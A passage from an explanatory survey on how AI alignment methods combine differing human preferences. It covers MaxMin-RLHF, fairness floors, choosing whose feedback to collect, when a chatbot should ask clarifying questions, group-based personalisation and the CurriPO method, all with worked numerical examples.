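| Proportional veto core | 60% | 0.6 | 2 | 1.16 |
| Quantile fairness | 50% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Sum with a floor at random choice | 50% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.3 |

MaxMin-RLHF usually chooses A, the answer that matters less to the people who prefer it. The larger group gets only 1 even from A, its favourite, so it needs A most of the time to keep up with the smaller group. An objective that protects the worst off therefore does not always protect the minority or the people with the most at stake.

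The harm floor forces an even split because any lean towards one answer hurts somebody. It is less restrictive if the model also answers other questions. Suppose that on a second question the larger group prefers C to D by 3 and the smaller group prefers D to C by 1. If the model chooses B and C, then compared with random choice, the larger group loses 0.5 on the first question and gains 1.5 on the second, while the smaller group gains 2.5 and loses 0.5. Both groups gain overall, and these choices also give the highest possible sum.

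Wojtowicz and colleagues tried the method on the chatbot preferences of 2,387 people, fitting a separate set of preferences to each person's choices. Under both the plain sum and pooled RLHF, some people did worse than with random answers. The floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, mainly because a few people's floors were hard to meet. Including one of these people made everyone else worse off. However, the estimates of how each person affected the others were unreliable, since those from separate halves of the data had a correlation of only 0.39.

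### Whose feedback to collect and what to ask

Before combining people's preferences, designers have to learn them, and their budget for human feedback is limited. One way to save money is to let a language model guess what each person would choose. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study which of these guesses to replace with real answers. They define Uᵢ as one minus the average squared error in the training labels for person i, and choose comparisons to maximise

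Σ wᵢ · (Uᵢ + ε)^ρ / ρ

Here wᵢ is a fixed priority, ε is a small positive constant, and a lower ρ favours people whose preferences the data represent badly. The researchers used ρ = −5 and ε = 0.5 in their main tests. With these values, a small improvement for someone at 0.7 counts about 2.5 times as much as the same improvement for someone at 0.9.

This objective is additive, and each new label improves only one person's term, so only the shared budget links the people. If the program takes each person's most valuable labels first, further labels for that person add less. The program can therefore choose the most valuable comparison to label at each step and still find the best overall set. Ding and colleagues prove this for their estimated objective.

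In their tests, the researchers gave priority to a chosen tenth of the people and to those with poor labels. Replacing 20% of the AI's guesses with true labels closed 75% to 86% of the gap in predictive performance between a model trained only on guesses and one trained only on true labels. The tests used synthetic preferences, so the benefit for real people could differ.

A chatbot can also ask its user about their preferences. *When to Ask a Question* models these preferences as n yes-or-no features of the answer, such as whether an email should open with a greeting. There are two types of user with opposite typical preferences, and each of a user's preferences differs from their type's with probability p. The system asks about k features and guesses the rest. The user's utility is n − k − B, where B is the number of wrong guesses. To maximise average utility, the system should infer the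 user's likely type and guess that type's typical preferences.

Suppose n = 10, p = 0.1 and 85% of users belong to the larger type. If the system asks nothing, it fills in the larger type's preferences, so users of that type expect a utility of 9 and the others expect 1, an average of 7.8. Asking one question lowers everyone's maximum utility by 1 but reveals the right type 90% of the time, so both types expect 7.38. A designer who maximises the utilitarian sum would ask nothing, while one who uses maximin across the two types would ask the question. Designers who apply Nash welfare or standard Gini welfare to these expected utilities would also ask it, because it raises Nash welfare from 6.5 to 7.38 and Gini welfare from 6.8 to 7.38. An additive objective that gives priority to the worse off, such as Nash welfare, is therefore enough to change the decision.

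If the system cannot ask, a maximin designer would change how it fills in the answer. Using five typical preferences from each type gives everyone an expected utility of 5, which removes the inequality but lowers the average from 7.8 to 5. Asking a question achieves equality with a much smaller loss of utility. *When to Ask a Question* similarly concludes that asking more questions allows better personalisation and reduces inequality. It adds that aversion to inequality can also make a model's outputs more diverse.

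Under the utilitarian sum, how each user is treated also depends on the other users. If the larger type's share fell below about 80%, asking one question would give a higher average utility than asking none, so everyone would have to answer it. The question would also serve some users badly, because the 10% whose answer is unusual for their type would be served according to the wrong type's preferences and have an expected utility of only 0.9.

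### Does personalisation solve the problem?

If a chatbot knows which users prefer A and which prefer B, and each answer affects only the person who asked for it, it can give every user the answer they prefer, like the news service with a separate feed for each reader.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, develop a method that moves towards this ideal using one comparison per user. It learns a single policy that depends on which groups a user belongs to, and the groups may overlap. Its guarantee approaches the best possible distortion bound for every group at once as the number of comparisons grows. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 under this method, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning.

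The benefit of personalising by group depends on how well group membership predicts people's tastes. If it doesn't predict them at all, the worst-case limit is the same as without personalisation. Small groups also need more data overall, because the main part of a group's error bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons from that group. To get the same bound, a group with 1% of the users needs about 100 times as many comparisons across all users as a group that includes everybody.

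Even an accurate reward model for each user may not be enough, because some reward models are harder to optimise than others. *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) addresses this with CurriPO, a method that keeps every policy it trains as a possible starting point for the next user. At each stage, it selects the user whom the existing policies serve worst, excluding those served so badly that training would probably fail. It starts from the policy that suits this user best and trains it on that user's reward model. At the end, each user gets the saved policy that their reward model scores highest.

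Kim and Choi tested CurriPO on two simulated robots, with scripted users who preferred different speeds, heights or levels of energy use. With 12 users, CurriPO's average satisfaction was about 1.2 to 2.1 times that of the best competing method in each test. For one robot, for example, CurriPO reached 0.51, compared with 0.39 for the best competitor and 0.34 for ordinary training on each user's reward model. CurriPO took 1.1 hours to train, compared with 2.6 hours for ordinary training. With 100 users, satisfaction was about the same as with 12, but ordinary training took 22 hours, so training a separate policy for each user soon becomes slow.

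What one user received did not affect the others, so each user's best possible policy did not depend on the other users. But the policy CurriPO found for one user could depend on which other users were included, because another user's policy might be a good starting point. The tests used simple robots, so they are only weak evidence about language models.

A provider could also leave preferences out of the main training and apply them afterwards. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) analyses a system that predicts whether an event will happen. Under certain conditions, building one set of preferences into its training makes it discard distinctions that people with other preferences would need. Applying preferences later keeps those distinctions, which is useful if the users or their aims may change. But this works only if people apply their preferences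 correctly, and Gans shows that when that takes too much effort, building preferences into the training can be better.

None of these methods can give everyone their favourite when a single output affects several people with different preferences. Suppose an assistant has to choose the time of a weekly meeting for a team of five. Three people each prefer the morning by 1 unit of utility, and two each prefer the afternoon by 5. The afternoon wins by 10 to 3 if the assistant adds up utilities, but the morning wins a majority vote. If the assistant serves only the person who opened the app, the time depends on who opened it first. Knowing each person's preferences exactly avoids the errors of pooled comparisons, but the designers still have to choose a welfare function.

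Sometimes the people who give feedback are not the people the decision affects. In the kidney study that Wojtowicz and colleagues used, participants chose which of two patients should get a kidney, based on features such as years on the waiting list and expected years of life gained. Maximising the sum of the participants' utilities gives the kidney to the patient they most want to have it, on balance. That sum leaves out the patients' own utilities, so the patients' interests count only as far as the participants care about them.
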